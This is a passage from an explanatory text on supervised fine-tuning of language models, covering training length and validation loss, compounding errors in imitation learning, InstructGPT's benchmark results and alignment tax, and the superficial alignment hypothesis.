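Flawed examples do not always do much harm, however. Kopiczko and colleagues had a Qwen3 model write long solutions to mathematics problems, then trained one copy of Olmo 3 7B on solutions with correct final answers and another on solutions with incorrect ones. After 16 epochs, the copy trained on incorrect solutions scored 40.0% on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and the copy trained on correct solutions scored 37.3%. On the 2025 competition, they scored 33.3% and 34.2% respectively. The researchers suggest that the incorrect solutions came from harder problems and so contained more demanding reasoning. A solution can also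 contain many sound steps before it reaches a wrong answer, and the model is trained on those steps too.

### How long to train

Ouyang and colleagues trained the SFT models that they evaluated as standalone models for 16 epochs, lowering the learning rate along a cosine curve. They also used dropout at a rate of 0.2, which randomly blanks out a fifth of certain values inside the network at each step and makes memorisation harder. For the largest model, they used batches of eight demonstrations, so 16 epochs came to roughly 25,000 updates. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning started from separate models trained for only two epochs.

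Developers hold back some demonstrations and periodically compute the loss on them to detect memorisation. This validation loss usually falls at first, then rises as the model begins to learn details of the training set that don't carry over to new prompts. The conventional advice is to stop training at the lowest point. InstructGPT's SFT models passed that point after one epoch, but training for more epochs improved both their reward-model scores and their human ratings. OpenAI therefore kept training, and chose the final SFT models by their reward-model scores on held-out prompts.

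The example of the careful and careless answers suggests how this can happen. With repeated training, a model becomes more confident in one way of answering. If a held-out demonstration answers in another way, the loss on it rises steeply, even though the model's own answer may be just as good or better. InstructGPT's contractors had different habits, so held-out demonstrations must often have differed from the model's preferred way of answering.

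*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) describes a similar effect in pretraining. In its experiment, a one-billion-parameter model trained for 64 epochs on the same 1.5 billion tokens. Validation loss began to rise, but scores on multiple-choice tests continued to improve. The model only has to assign a higher probability to the right option than to the wrong ones on such tests, and the gap between the right and wrong options kept widening.

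Kopiczko and colleagues found that repeating long reasoning demonstrations during training helped a great deal. They trained each base model for 51,200 updates, using one demonstration per update, and varied the number of different demonstrations. Olmo 3 7B averaged 17% on three mathematics and science tests after one pass through 51,200 demonstrations, and 39% after 32 passes through 1,600. Validation loss rose with repetition, even though the test scores improved.

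Part of the gain came from models learning to end their answers, as in the cheese example. Models trained for one epoch finished only 24% of their answers within the 30,000-token limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs, and an unfinished answer gets no credit. Too much repetition hurt the smaller Qwen3-4B, which did best with eight epochs, at 29%, and had fallen to 12% by 128 epochs.

O'Neill and colleagues reached a different conclusion on Baseten's customer tasks. Beyond about two epochs, validation loss rose, the judged quality of responses did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions. Among runs with the same model, dataset and method, lower validation loss usually went with better responses, though the strength of the relationship varied widely. Validation loss was not a reliable way to compare models from different families.

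Validation loss was also a good guide for programming problems in *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026). On one benchmark it fell from 0.409 in the first epoch to 0.389 in the second, then climbed to 0.501 by the fifth. The model from the epoch with the lowest loss was also among the best at solving problems when allowed many attempts. In *EvoLM* (2025), scores on problems like those in the training data rose until about the eighth epoch, but heavy fine-tuning did not reliably help on other kinds of problem and sometimes hurt.

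Differences in the data may explain some of this disagreement. A model revised each response in Baseten's datasets until it met the customer's standard, so the held-out responses were consistent and a good model should assign them high probability. InstructGPT's contractors wrote much less uniform responses. But the studies also differ in their models, tasks and response lengths, and none of these comparisons isolates the cause. Validation loss is useful for comparing similar runs, but a developer deciding when to stop training also needs to test the model's own responses.

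### When errors lead to more errors

During SFT, the model predicts each token of a response from the expert's text up to that point, but in use it continues its own text. If it makes a mistake early, the text so far may be unlike anything in the demonstrations, which makes another mistake more likely. The demonstrations seldom show how to recover, because their writers did not make the model's mistakes.

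Researchers working on robots and self-driving cars met this problem long before chat assistants existed. They call the method behaviour cloning, which means training a policy to predict what an expert would do in each situation. For a language model, as Sun explains, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed that errors can compound, and derived a bound on the resulting loss of performance that grows with the square of the task's length.

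The reasoning can be set out for a response of T tokens. Suppose that, as long as the imitator has followed the expert so far, it departs from the expert at each step with probability ε. Suppose also that a bad step costs 1 point. In the worst case, a single departure at step t ruins that step and all the later ones, at a cost of T − t + 1. Adding up over all the steps, the expected cost is at most

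ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = ε × T(T + 1)/2

With an error rate of one in a thousand, this allows about 5 bad steps in a response of 100 tokens and about 20 in a response of 200. If errors did not lead to further errors, the expected numbers would be 0.1 and 0.2.

Quadratic growth is a worst case, although it does occur in some simple constructed problems. In text, a mistake often does less damage. An odd adjective rarely spoils the rest of a letter, though a wrong sign early in a calculation may make everything after it wrong.

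Ross and Bagnell proposed training over several episodes in which control passes gradually from the expert to the imitator, and tested this on a racing game and Mario Bros. An equivalent method for language models would be expensive because people would have to take over many faulty, half-finished responses.

### A better bound for log loss

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that the log loss language models already use can avoid this quadratic growth under certain conditions. The older analysis starts from the average error per step and then accounts for each error spreading to later steps. The log loss allows a different analysis because its sum over tokens is minus the logarithm of the probability of the whole response, so minimising it fits the model to the expert's distribution over whole responses.

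They measure how good the fit is with the squared Hellinger distance, D². For each possible response, this takes the square root of the imitator's probability minus the square root of the expert's, squares the difference, and adds up the results. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical. Suppose that training chooses from M possible policies, one of which is the expert's, using n demonstrations. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

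D² ≤ 2 log(M/δ) / n

If the expert always responds to a given situation in the same way, the imitator's expected reward is at most 4R × D² below the expert's, where R is the largest total reward that a response can earn. Foster and colleagues combine the two results into a single guarantee:

shortfall ≤ 8R × log(2M/δ) / n

The length of the response does not appear in this formula. The proof uses the chance that the imitator departs from the expert anywhere in the response. Until the first departure, both have written the same text, so this chance is the same whichever of them is writing. An error measured on the expert's text therefore also applies to the imitator's text, and a response that goes wrong can lose at most R in total.

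In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's did not grow as the tasks got longer. The results for small language models were less clear.

Language models fit some of the conditions well. The same weights must serve every position in the response, as they do in a transformer, the kind of network behind these models. With separate weights for each position, the number of possible policies would grow rapidly with length, and the quadratic growth could return. The total reward must also stay within a fixed limit, which is reasonable if a person gives each response a single overall rating. If every token can earn a point, the limit R equals the length of the response, and the shortfall can grow in proportion to that length.

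The theory fits human demonstrators less well because people do not always answer the same prompt in the same way. For experts who vary like this, Foster and colleagues give a weaker guarantee, in which the shortfall shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of demonstrations. With one overall rating per response, this guarantee still does not depend on response length. But if every token can earn a point, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length, and no other imitation method avoids this in general.

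The theory also assumes that some setting of the model's weights would reproduce the expert exactly. That is doubtful for a language model that imitates dozens of people, who may have knowledge that the model lacks. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption and shows that the error can again grow with the length of the response. In some problems, the best available policy is at a squared Hellinger distance d from the expert, but next-token training chooses one whose squared distance is roughly d times the length of the response, up to a ceiling.

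Changing the loss cannot fully solve this. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any loss that adds up separate terms for each token has the same limitation. A method that compares whole responses can avoid it in principle, but needs an impractical amount of computation. The problem was probably minor for InstructGPT's contractor-written demonstrations, because most of the responses were short. It could matter more for reasoning models, since Kopiczko and colleagues used demonstrations of up to 10,000 tokens.

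## Summarisation, question answering and translation before and after fine-tuning

OpenAI tested InstructGPT on prompts from customers whose data it had kept out of training. Its contractors compared each model's responses with those of the largest SFT model. Ouyang and colleagues report that the models trained with reinforcement learning did best, followed by the SFT models, GPT-3 with a well-chosen few-shot prompt, and GPT-3 without such a prompt. In direct comparisons between the largest versions, contractors preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time and to few-shot GPT-3 71% of the time.

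Those two percentages roughly show how far prompting alone can go. Chess ratings convert win rates into distances by taking the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, the few-shot prompt covered a little under half the distance from GPT-3 to InstructGPT, and SFT and reinforcement learning together covered the rest. Training also mattered more than size, since contractors preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

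The contractors also recorded that GPT-3 more often failed to attempt the right task, ignored explicit limits such as a maximum of two paragraphs, or made up information when it should have used only the text supplied. A second group of contractors, who had produced no training data, had similar preferences. The ratings therefore reflect more than the tastes of the people who wrote the demonstrations, although OpenAI hired both groups through the same suppliers.

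These ratings average over all customer requests. About 4% of the requests were for summaries and less than 3% were questions about a supplied text, while translation was only part of a rewriting category that made up about 7%. Separate experiments show the effect on each task more clearly.

### Summaries of Reddit posts

Reddit users often end a long post with "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", and a summary of a sentence or two. A base model trained on many such pages can summarise a post if the prompt ends with that label. Stiennon and colleagues gave their models the forum's name, the title and the post, followed by "TL;DR:". They filled the rest of the base models' prompts with example posts and good summaries. After SFT, the models no longer needed the examples.

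The people who wrote the posts had already summarised them, and these summaries served as the demonstrations. From about three million posts, the researchers selected 123,169 and held back about 5% of these for validation. They kept only posts with summaries of 24 to 48 tokens, which made it easier to compare summaries of similar length later. Summaries of fewer than 16 tokens were usually poor in any case. A model trained on this data learns to write a summary in the voice of the person who posted and to stop at roughly the right length.

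Stiennon and colleagues measured quality by having contractors choose between a model's summary of a post and the poster's own. A model that matched the posters would win half of these comparisons. An SFT model with about 13 billion parameters won 43%, while a model a tenth of that size won 61% after RLHF.

One of their examples, which they chose because it is short, shows how the two models' summaries can differ. A 20-year-old man asks for advice about his first date, a bicycle ride to the beach the next day. The SFT model's summary mentions a trip to the beach with a girl he met a few days ago, with questions about what to bring and what to do. It leaves out that he has never been on a date before, which is the main reason he is asking. The RLHF model's summary includes this, along with the cycling, his nerves and his "Thanks!" at the end.

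The RLHF summary is also the longest of the three, and the RLHF models tended to write longer summaries. People might prefer a longer summary simply because it can cover more of the post. After the researchers controlled for length, the preference for the RLHF models' summaries over the posters' own fell by about five percentage points, but the 6.7-billion-parameter model's summaries were still preferred in about 65% of comparisons. At that size, length accounted for about a third of the gap between SFT and RLHF.

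Contractors also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. RLHF improved all four ratings, coverage the most. The 6.7-billion-parameter RLHF model scored 7 for overall quality on 45% of its summaries, compared with 20% for the SFT model of the same size and 23% for the posters. The SFT model scored close to the people it imitated, as one would expect if imitation worked well.

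However, the comparisons were collected with more care than the demonstrations. The demonstrations were existing summaries by Reddit users, whereas contractors trained and monitored by OpenAI spent thousands of hours making the comparisons. Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to collect an equivalent amount of high-quality demonstrations. An SFT model trained on careful summaries by the same contractors might well have narrowed the gap.

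Poor demonstrations were an even bigger problem in a standard dataset of news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. OpenAI's contractors preferred an article's first three sentences to its reference summary. A model that imitated these references perfectly would therefore do worse than a program that copied those three sentences. The RLHF model, which had trained only on Reddit posts, did almost as well on the news articles as a model of the same size fine-tuned on the news summaries, even though its summaries were about half as long.

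Both datasets also make automatic scoring difficult. Researchers often score summaries with ROUGE, which counts the words and phrases that a summary shares with a reference. Contractors preferred the summary with the higher ROUGE score about 57% of the time when both summaries came from SFT models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, when both came from the RLHF model. Once a model writes better summaries than the reference, similarity to the reference is a poor measure of quality. The question answering and translation tests that OpenAI later used for InstructGPT also compare outputs with references.

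### Questions about a passage

In a reading comprehension test, the prompt contains a passage and a question about it, so the model doesn't need to already know the answer. Base models can do this fairly well before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on demonstrations trains them to take the answer from the passage, keep it short, and give a set reply when the passage doesn't contain the answer.

OpenAI wrote most of these conventions into its test prompts. For SQuAD v2, a set of questions about short background passages, the prompt included instructions to use the passage and to write "Not in background" if the information was missing. QuAC is similar, but its questions form a conversation, so the prompt also included the earlier questions and answers. The testing software kept only the first line of each response, so GPT-3 could invent another question on the next line without losing marks.

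Both tests use a measure called F1, which compares the words of the model's answer with those of a reference answer:

F1 = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

If the reference is "two weeks" and the model writes "It lasted for two weeks", the F1 score is 4/7, or 57%, although the answer is correct. A model that has learned to reply in full sentences can lose many points this way.

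These are the F1 scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, where PPO means the version trained with reinforcement learning. OpenAI mixed pretraining text into the reinforcement learning stage for the version in the last column, which it normally called InstructGPT.

| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, instruction only | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
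| SQuAD v2, with worked examples | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| QuAC, instruction only | 42.6 | 45.2 | 34.5 | 41.6 |
| QuAC, with worked examples | 45.4 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 47.0 |

On reading comprehension, SFT lowered the score on SQuAD v2 but raised it on QuAC. On DROP, which also requires counting and simple arithmetic, the score fell from 27.5 to 15.8 when the prompt had only an instruction. With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-3 scored 35.3 and the SFT model 35.9. The SFT model had evidently kept its ability to answer these questions, and the examples restored its performance, perhaps by showing what kind of answer the test expected.

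Scores fell further after plain reinforcement learning. The PPO model scored well below GPT-3 on both tests in the table, with or without examples. However, reinforcement learning does not explain the whole difference between the SFT and PPO columns, because PPO started from a separate SFT model with a shorter training run.

### Learning to use a browser

Some tasks require a format that does not appear in the pretraining text. In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) wanted GPT-3 to look up answers on the web before writing them. They built a text-only browser with a short list of commands, such as running a search, following a link, scrolling down or quoting a passage. GPT-3 needed training to use the browser because it had never seen the format of the commands.

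OpenAI recorded about 6,000 demonstrations of contractors answering questions with a graphical version of the browser. More than 90% of the questions came from ELI5 ("explain like I'm five"), a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. At each step, the model received a written summary of the situation, including the question and the visible part of the current page, and SFT trained it to produce the command the contractor had chosen. Each quote command saved a passage as a reference. When the browsing ended, the model wrote an answer using the question and its saved references.

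These demonstrations taught the model which sources to open, what to quote, and when to stop looking, as well as a style of answer. The model had already learned to read and write during pretraining.

The best version of WebGPT used the SFT model to produce 64 answers to each question and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Contractors preferred these answers to the demonstrators' own 56% of the time, and to the most popular Reddit answer 69% of the time. Nakano and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with demonstrators, partly because many ELI5 questions receive only a few low-effort answers. People who ask there also want original, simple explanations, but OpenAI had not asked its contractors to judge answers on those qualities.

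Neither figure measures SFT alone. Contractors preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the SFT model 68% of the time. If preferences combine the way chess ratings do, the SFT model alone would have beaten its demonstrators in about 37% of comparisons. This is only a rough estimate, but it resembles the summarisation result, in which a model trained by imitation came fairly close to matching the people it imitated.

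Reinforcement learning helped less than choosing among many answers. Contractors preferred the reinforcement-learning model's answers to the SFT model's 58% of the time. The gap was much wider until OpenAI used human ratings and reward-model scores to choose the SFT model's number of epochs and sampling temperature (which controls how often it picks less likely tokens). Comparison with a poorly tuned SFT model can therefore make reinforcement learning look more useful than it is.

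Each doubling of the number of demonstrations raised the reward-model score by about 0.13 points. A one-point lead means that people should prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time, and a 0.13-point lead means about 53%. At that rate, going from 6,000 demonstrations to 12,000 would have taken a lot of work for a barely noticeable improvement.

### French into English

OpenAI tested InstructGPT's translation on 1,500 French sentences. Each prompt contained an instruction, the sentence after the label "French:", and then the label "English:", after which the model was to write the translation. This format was enough to get GPT-3 to translate. OpenAI scored the translations with BLEU, which measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100.

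With no worked examples, the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 scored 38.9. The SFT model scored 36.9, the PPO model 24.2, and the PPO model with pretraining text 34.3. Adding 15 translated sentences to the prompt raised GPT-3's score to 39.9 and the two PPO models' scores to 26.6 and 36.8, but lowered the SFT model's to 35.1. Unlike on DROP, worked examples did not undo the loss from SFT.

The smaller SFT models' scores also fell, by about five points for the model with 1.3 billion parameters and by less than two for the one with 6 billion. Greater size didn't help the PPO models trained without pretraining text, as the largest scored a point lower than the middle one.

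Like ROUGE and F1, BLEU can give a good answer a low score because its wording differs from the reference. For one test sentence, "I am paid decently, but not extravagantly" and "I get decent pay, though nothing extravagant" are both reasonable translations, but they share no two consecutive words. A drop of two points could therefore come from harmless changes in wording, though a drop of almost 15 points is harder to explain this way.

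### Why ratings rose while scores fell

Contractors rated InstructGPT higher than GPT-3 even though it scored lower on several public tests. This is partly because customers mostly wanted open-ended writing, which these tests did not measure. About 96% of OpenAI's prompts were in English, so the demonstrations and comparisons included very little translation. A model that gets much better at writing emails and stories and somewhat worse at translating French will still get a higher average rating.

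The tests also did not measure GPT-3's tendency to continue a request with more requests or to keep writing after an answer, which SFT fixed. The test prompts had clear instructions and labels, and the software discarded everything after the first line. An answer followed by three invented questions could therefore get full marks on SQuAD v2, although a customer who had asked one question would be unhappy with it.

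Word-matching measures probably account for another part of the decline, since they penalise correct answers that use unexpected words. But neither these measures nor wordy answers can explain the small decline on HellaSwag, a test of common sense in which the model writes no answer. The software compares the probabilities that the model gives to several possible endings of a paragraph, adjusts for length, and takes the most likely ending as the model's choice. GPT-3 chose correctly 78.1% of the time, the SFT model 75.3% and the PPO model 74.3%.

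Changes to the training provide further evidence that the low scores did not come only from a harmless change in style. OpenAI reduced most of the losses by continuing to train the model on ordinary web text during reinforcement learning. Each update to the weights combined an adjustment based on the reward with one based on predicting the next token of pretraining text, using eight times as many pieces of pretraining text as responses. This extra practice might have raised the scores by bringing back GPT-3's style, but that should also have made the model less pleasant to use, and Ouyang and colleagues found little change in the contractors' preferences.

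The simplest explanation is that reinforcement learning had weakened some abilities that customers' prompts rarely required, and that the pretraining text kept them in use. The model with pretraining text overtook GPT-3 on HellaSwag, reaching 80.7%, but remained behind it on DROP, SQuAD v2 and translation when the prompt had only an instruction. A larger KL penalty was not an adequate substitute for the pretraining text, since even 100 times the usual penalty did not restore the smallest model's scores on DROP and SQuAD v2.

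Ouyang and colleagues call this kind of loss an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of capability that comes from training a model to do what its users intend. They worried that developers might avoid a training method that made models more helpful if it also made them noticeably less capable. For InstructGPT, the loss was fairly small once the pretraining text was included, but it affected the kind of well-defined task that researchers had long used to measure progress.

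### Translation from 32 sentence pairs

InstructGPT's training was not meant to improve translation. When demonstrations do cover translation, very few can be enough. In *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Translate*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) used the 7-billion-parameter base version of Meta's Llama 2. Given an instruction and no examples, the model sometimes began with an acceptable translation but then often kept writing, so the researchers decided they could not score it fairly in this form.

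They fine-tuned the model on sets of 16 to about 75,000 sentence pairs, then tested it on 11 translation directions, such as German to English. They split the smaller sets as evenly as possible among ten directions, so the set of 32 pairs had only three or four examples per direction. Even so, the model trained on those 32 pairs matched or beat three general-purpose assistants of similar size on average, including Meta's chat version of Llama 2.

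Further data helped much less. The researchers scored translations with COMET, a trained model that uses a scale of 0 to 100 and depends less on exact wording than BLEU does. Going from 32 to 1,024 pairs raised the average score by 2 points, and going from there to the full set raised it by another 0.5. Tiny datasets worked less well for English to Chinese and English to Japanese, where fine-tuning on 32 or 64 pairs gave worse results than putting one worked example in the base model's prompt.

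Thirty-two sentence pairs contain too little vocabulary and grammar to teach a model to translate between English and five other languages, so Llama 2 must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining. As in the cheese example, the pairs mainly taught it to give the translation directly and then stop.

A model can also learn the wrong rule from demonstrations. Zhu and colleagues trained copies of Llama 2 on 1,024 translation pairs in a single direction. Those trained only on German to English or only on Chinese to English could translate into English from all the languages tested, with at least 98.6% of the score of a model trained on every direction. They did much worse when asked to translate out of English, and often repeated the English sentence. Every response in their training data had been in English, so "write English" fitted the demonstrations as well as "translate into the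 language requested". Training on a direction without English, such as German to French, did not cause this problem.

Models learned from flawed demonstrations just as readily. In another experiment, the researchers replaced the German side of English-to-German pairs with word-by-word machine translations. When given a German sentence meaning "I find that really annoying", the model wrote "The find I honestly said very annoying." These demonstrations contained no clumsy English translations, but the model had learned to translate word by word into German and did the same in the opposite direction. As few as 32 flawed examples could noticeably reduce quality.

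The same method worked poorly for languages that the model hardly knew. Icelandic and Hausa each made up less than 0.005% of Llama 2's identified pretraining text. After fine-tuning on 1,024 sentence pairs, the model produced words in these languages, but its translations often meant something quite different from the originals. It did only modestly better than a model trained on just German and English. For such languages, a developer needs either much more translated text or a better base model.

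### Translation models in 2026

Recent translation models use far more data, and their developers choose demonstrations and rewards to suit the task. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) reports scores for a 1,600-language system after extended pretraining, then after SFT, and finally after reinforcement learning. For single sentences translated into English, the score rose from 0.725 before SFT to 0.732 after it and 0.741 after reinforcement learning. For whole paragraphs, the scores were 0.527, 0.549 and 0.555. SFT made little difference to translation out of English.

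These gains are small because the model could already translate when SFT began. Still, reinforcement learning improved translation here, whereas it had greatly lowered InstructGPT's translation score. InstructGPT's reward model reflected what contractors liked in responses to a wide range of mostly English requests. Rewarding translations for their quality favours preserving and improving the skill.

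The *TranslateGemma Technical Report* (2026) describes a detailed example of this approach. Google's translation researchers started with its released, open Gemma 3 models, which were already good at many languages. For about 85 language pairs, they had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, write 128 translations of each source text. As the demonstration, they chose the one that scored highest on an automatic quality measure. This produced up to 10,000 examples per pair. For many other languages, which had less text available, they used human translations.

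Another 30% of the SFT data consisted of general instructions unrelated to translation, taken from Gemma 3's own training. Google's idea was similar to OpenAI's use of pretraining text, but the aim here was to stop the model from forgetting how to do other things as it trained on translation.

The reinforcement learning stage combined several rewards. Two models estimated how serious the errors in a translation were, a third detected phrases that a native speaker would not use, and a fourth scored general abilities such as reasoning and following instructions. Another measure compared the translation with the Gemini-written reference. Some rewards applied to particular words or phrases, so training could discourage a bad phrase without penalising the whole translation equally.

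The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, improved from 4.04 to 3.09 on MetricX, an automatic measure on which lower scores are better. Google had used a version of MetricX as one of the rewards, so some improvement on it was to be expected. The model's score on COMET, which was not used as a reward, rose from 83.1 to 84.4. The main results compare only the original Gemma 3 models with the finished ones, so they don't show how much SFT contributed.

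Google also had professional translators mark the errors in translations for ten language pairs. The largest TranslateGemma model did better than Gemma 3 on seven of them. The greatest relative improvement was for English to Marathi, where the error score fell from 4.7 to 3.1. The models were about equal on the two pairs that translated into German, although MetricX scores had clearly improved for English to German on a different set of texts.

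The error score for Japanese-to-English translation rose from 11.6 to 13.4. The new model mistranslated more names but made fewer errors of other kinds.

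## Whether demonstrations teach format or knowledge

Llama 2 could learn to translate from 32 sentence pairs because it had already picked up the languages in pretraining. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, proposed that nearly everything a chat assistant does works this way. According to their "superficial alignment hypothesis", a model acquires almost all of its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later training only teaches it which format to use with people. (Alignment here means any training that turns a base model into an assistant.)

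If demonstrations teach format rather than knowledge, a small set of well-written ones is enough, and an expert's specialist knowledge adds little to them. But if that view is wrong, a developer who collects only a few demonstrations may end up with a model that sounds more competent than it is.

### A thousand demonstrations

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 demonstrations, about 750,000 tokens, without reinforcement learning. The demonstrations were 400 answers from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 how-to articles from wikiHow, 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum, 200 examples they wrote themselves and 50 from a collection of research tasks. The researchers made the prompts as varied as possible, but the responses all resembled those of a helpful assistant.

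Crowd workers then compared LIMA's responses to 300 prompts with those of other models. They judged LIMA's response to be at least as good as GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Claude's in 46%, Bard's in 58% and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65%. LIMA also did better than the same LLaMA model trained on Alpaca's 52,000 model-written demonstrations. The researchers checked 50 of LIMA's responses and judged that 44 met the requirements of the prompt and 25 were excellent.

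Fine-tuning a smaller LLaMA model on more Stack Exchange answers did not raise ChatGPT's ratings of its helpfulness, even when the set was 16 times as large. Filtering the answers for quality and style raised the rating by half a point on a six-point scale.

The experiment with conversations is probably the best evidence for the hypothesis. After training on 1,000 single-turn demonstrations, LIMA failed on 15 of 42 turns in ten test conversations. After the researchers added 30 conversations to the training set, it failed on 1 of 46. Thirty conversations contain little information about how dialogue works, so the model had presumably learned most of what it knew about dialogue from pretraining.

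However, the crowd workers were judging which response they preferred, not whether it was correct. In one conversation that Zhou and colleagues print, LIMA writes a story in which Buzz Aldrin steps onto the Moon before Neil Armstrong, a few turns after correctly saying that Armstrong was first. A reader comparing two pleasant stories might not notice the error. *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, an online critique, objects that the LIMA paper contains no benchmark tests, which would have caught errors of this kind.

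### Prompting in place of fine-tuning

If SFT mainly selects a format, other methods should be able to select the same format. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) first measured how much a fine-tuned model's token choices differ from the base model's. For each token in the fine-tuned model's response, they gave the base model the same request and preceding text, then recorded how highly it ranked that token.

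The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and its chat version had the same most probable token at 77.7% of positions. At 92.2% of positions, the chat model's choice was among the base model's top three. The chat version had gone through RLHF as well as SFT, but the results were similar for Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, which were trained with SFT only. The tokens that changed most often were words such as "However", "Thank" and "Remember" and the beginnings of lists and refusals. Changes were most common near the start of a response. In a response about a breed of dog, the base model would have chosen the same words for the breed's name and weight.

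These percentages overstate how similar the two models are in use, because at every position the base model was given the text the chat model had written so far. Even a base model is unlikely to continue with more quiz questions after "Thank you for asking! The", but it would seldom write that opening by itself. Counting tokens also gives a wrong date the same weight as a different comma, as the SFT loss does.

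Lin and colleagues then tried to do without fine-tuning altogether. Their prompt, called URIAL, has general instructions for an assistant and three example responses, and is 1,011 tokens long. The examples imitate ChatGPT's style. They begin by engaging with the question, continue with a numbered list, and end with a friendly summary. On 1,000 requests, OpenAI's models rated the responses from 1 to 5 for six qualities, including helpfulness, factuality and safety. These are the averages:

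| Base model | Request only | With URIAL | Fine-tuned version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.46 (Vicuna, SFT) |
| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 (SFT) |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 (SFT and RLHF) |

So three examples in a prompt could match the fine-tuning these models received in 2023, at least by the rating models' scores. The style of the examples mattered a great deal. A prompt containing examples with plain answers, and no general instructions, raised Llama 2 7B only to 3.18. Its factuality rating was 3.56 with the plain examples and 4.16 with URIAL, even though the weights, and therefore whatever the model knew, were identical. The better prompt may have drawn out more of that knowledge, or the rater may have scored answers as more accurate because they were polished. Lin and colleagues thought fine-tuning might still be necessary for coding, mathematics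 and models that act as agents.

### Training on responses alone

In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on LIMA's responses but left each request blank, so the training never showed which response belonged to which request. In length-corrected comparisons judged by a language model, the resulting model won 43.3% of the time against a model trained on the complete demonstrations, where 50% would have meant equal quality. The base model won 2.4% of the time against the same opponent.

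The results were almost the same for OLMo, an earlier model from the developers of Olmo 3, who had not deliberately included any instruction data in its pretraining. The researchers also ruled out the explanation that the responses revealed the requests by repeating them. Slightly fewer than 10% of the responses began by repeating the request, and removing the repetition did not change the win rate.

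A model can learn to follow instructions from responses alone, because the base model can already match responses to requests. Hewitt and colleagues gave the base Llama 2 model a request and compared the probabilities it assigned to two good responses, one written for that request and one written for another. It gave the right response a higher probability 80.4% of the time, slightly more often than the model trained on complete demonstrations, at 77.4%. However, it gave some other continuation a higher probability than either response. Training on responses makes assistant-like text more probable in general, and the model's existing ability to match responses to requests then makes the fitting response more probable than others. Training only on poems also had part of this effect.

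The researchers even replaced the training with three handwritten rules. The first gradually raises the probability of ending the response, the second penalises repeated tokens, and the third changes the scores of 15 words by fixed amounts. They combined the rules with the base model by multiplying the two sets of probabilities and rescaling the results to add up to 1:

p(token) ∝ p_base(token) × p_rules(token)

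The combination did much worse than the model trained on complete demonstrations, winning 24.4% of comparisons with it. But that is about ten times the base model's win rate, even though the rules contain no information about any subject.

These experiments support the hypothesis for requests that a chat user might make, when the judge rewards clear and relevant answers. They provide less evidence about tasks where a well-presented answer can be wrong.

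### Where more demonstrations keep helping

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, used tests with definite answers. They trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral base models on between 100 and 10,000 demonstrations of a task, such as mathematics, coding or questions that require several facts. Scores kept rising, and roughly followed a power law:

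P ∝ D^(1/b)

P is the score, D is the number of demonstrations and b is a constant for the model and task. Each doubling of the data therefore multiplies the score by the same factor, 2^(1/b). The pattern cannot continue for ever, since no score can exceed 100%, but it had not levelled off in the way that LIMA's ratings had. (The researchers did this work at Scale AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in the answer.)

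They also trained two copies of Llama 3 8B, one on LIMA's 1,000 general demonstrations and one on 1,000 solutions to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. On new GSM8K problems, the first copy solved 14.7% and the second 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two copies' responses using the instructions from the LIMA paper, it rated the first copy's better 84.4% of the time and the second's better 0.24% of the time. Such a judge can evidently rate attractive presentation above a correct solution, which casts doubt on some of the evidence for the hypothesis.

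An analysis of the models' wrong answers separated formatting mistakes from mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic. The GSM8K demonstrations break each problem into smaller questions and put the final answer after a marker. After training on 100 demonstrations, the models had nearly stopped making mistakes in following this format. Reasoning and arithmetic mistakes became less common as the number of demonstrations increased to 1,000 and then to the full set of about 7,500.

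In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's outputs. The models improved in style, persona and following instructions, but fell short on factuality, coding and problem solving. Crowd workers still had trouble telling them from ChatGPT. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that imitating another developer's assistant cannot make up for a weak base model. This fits the first half of the hypothesis, since the missing abilities had to come from pretraining. It also shows that teaching format is not enough, because a model can learn an assistant's style and still give inaccurate answers.

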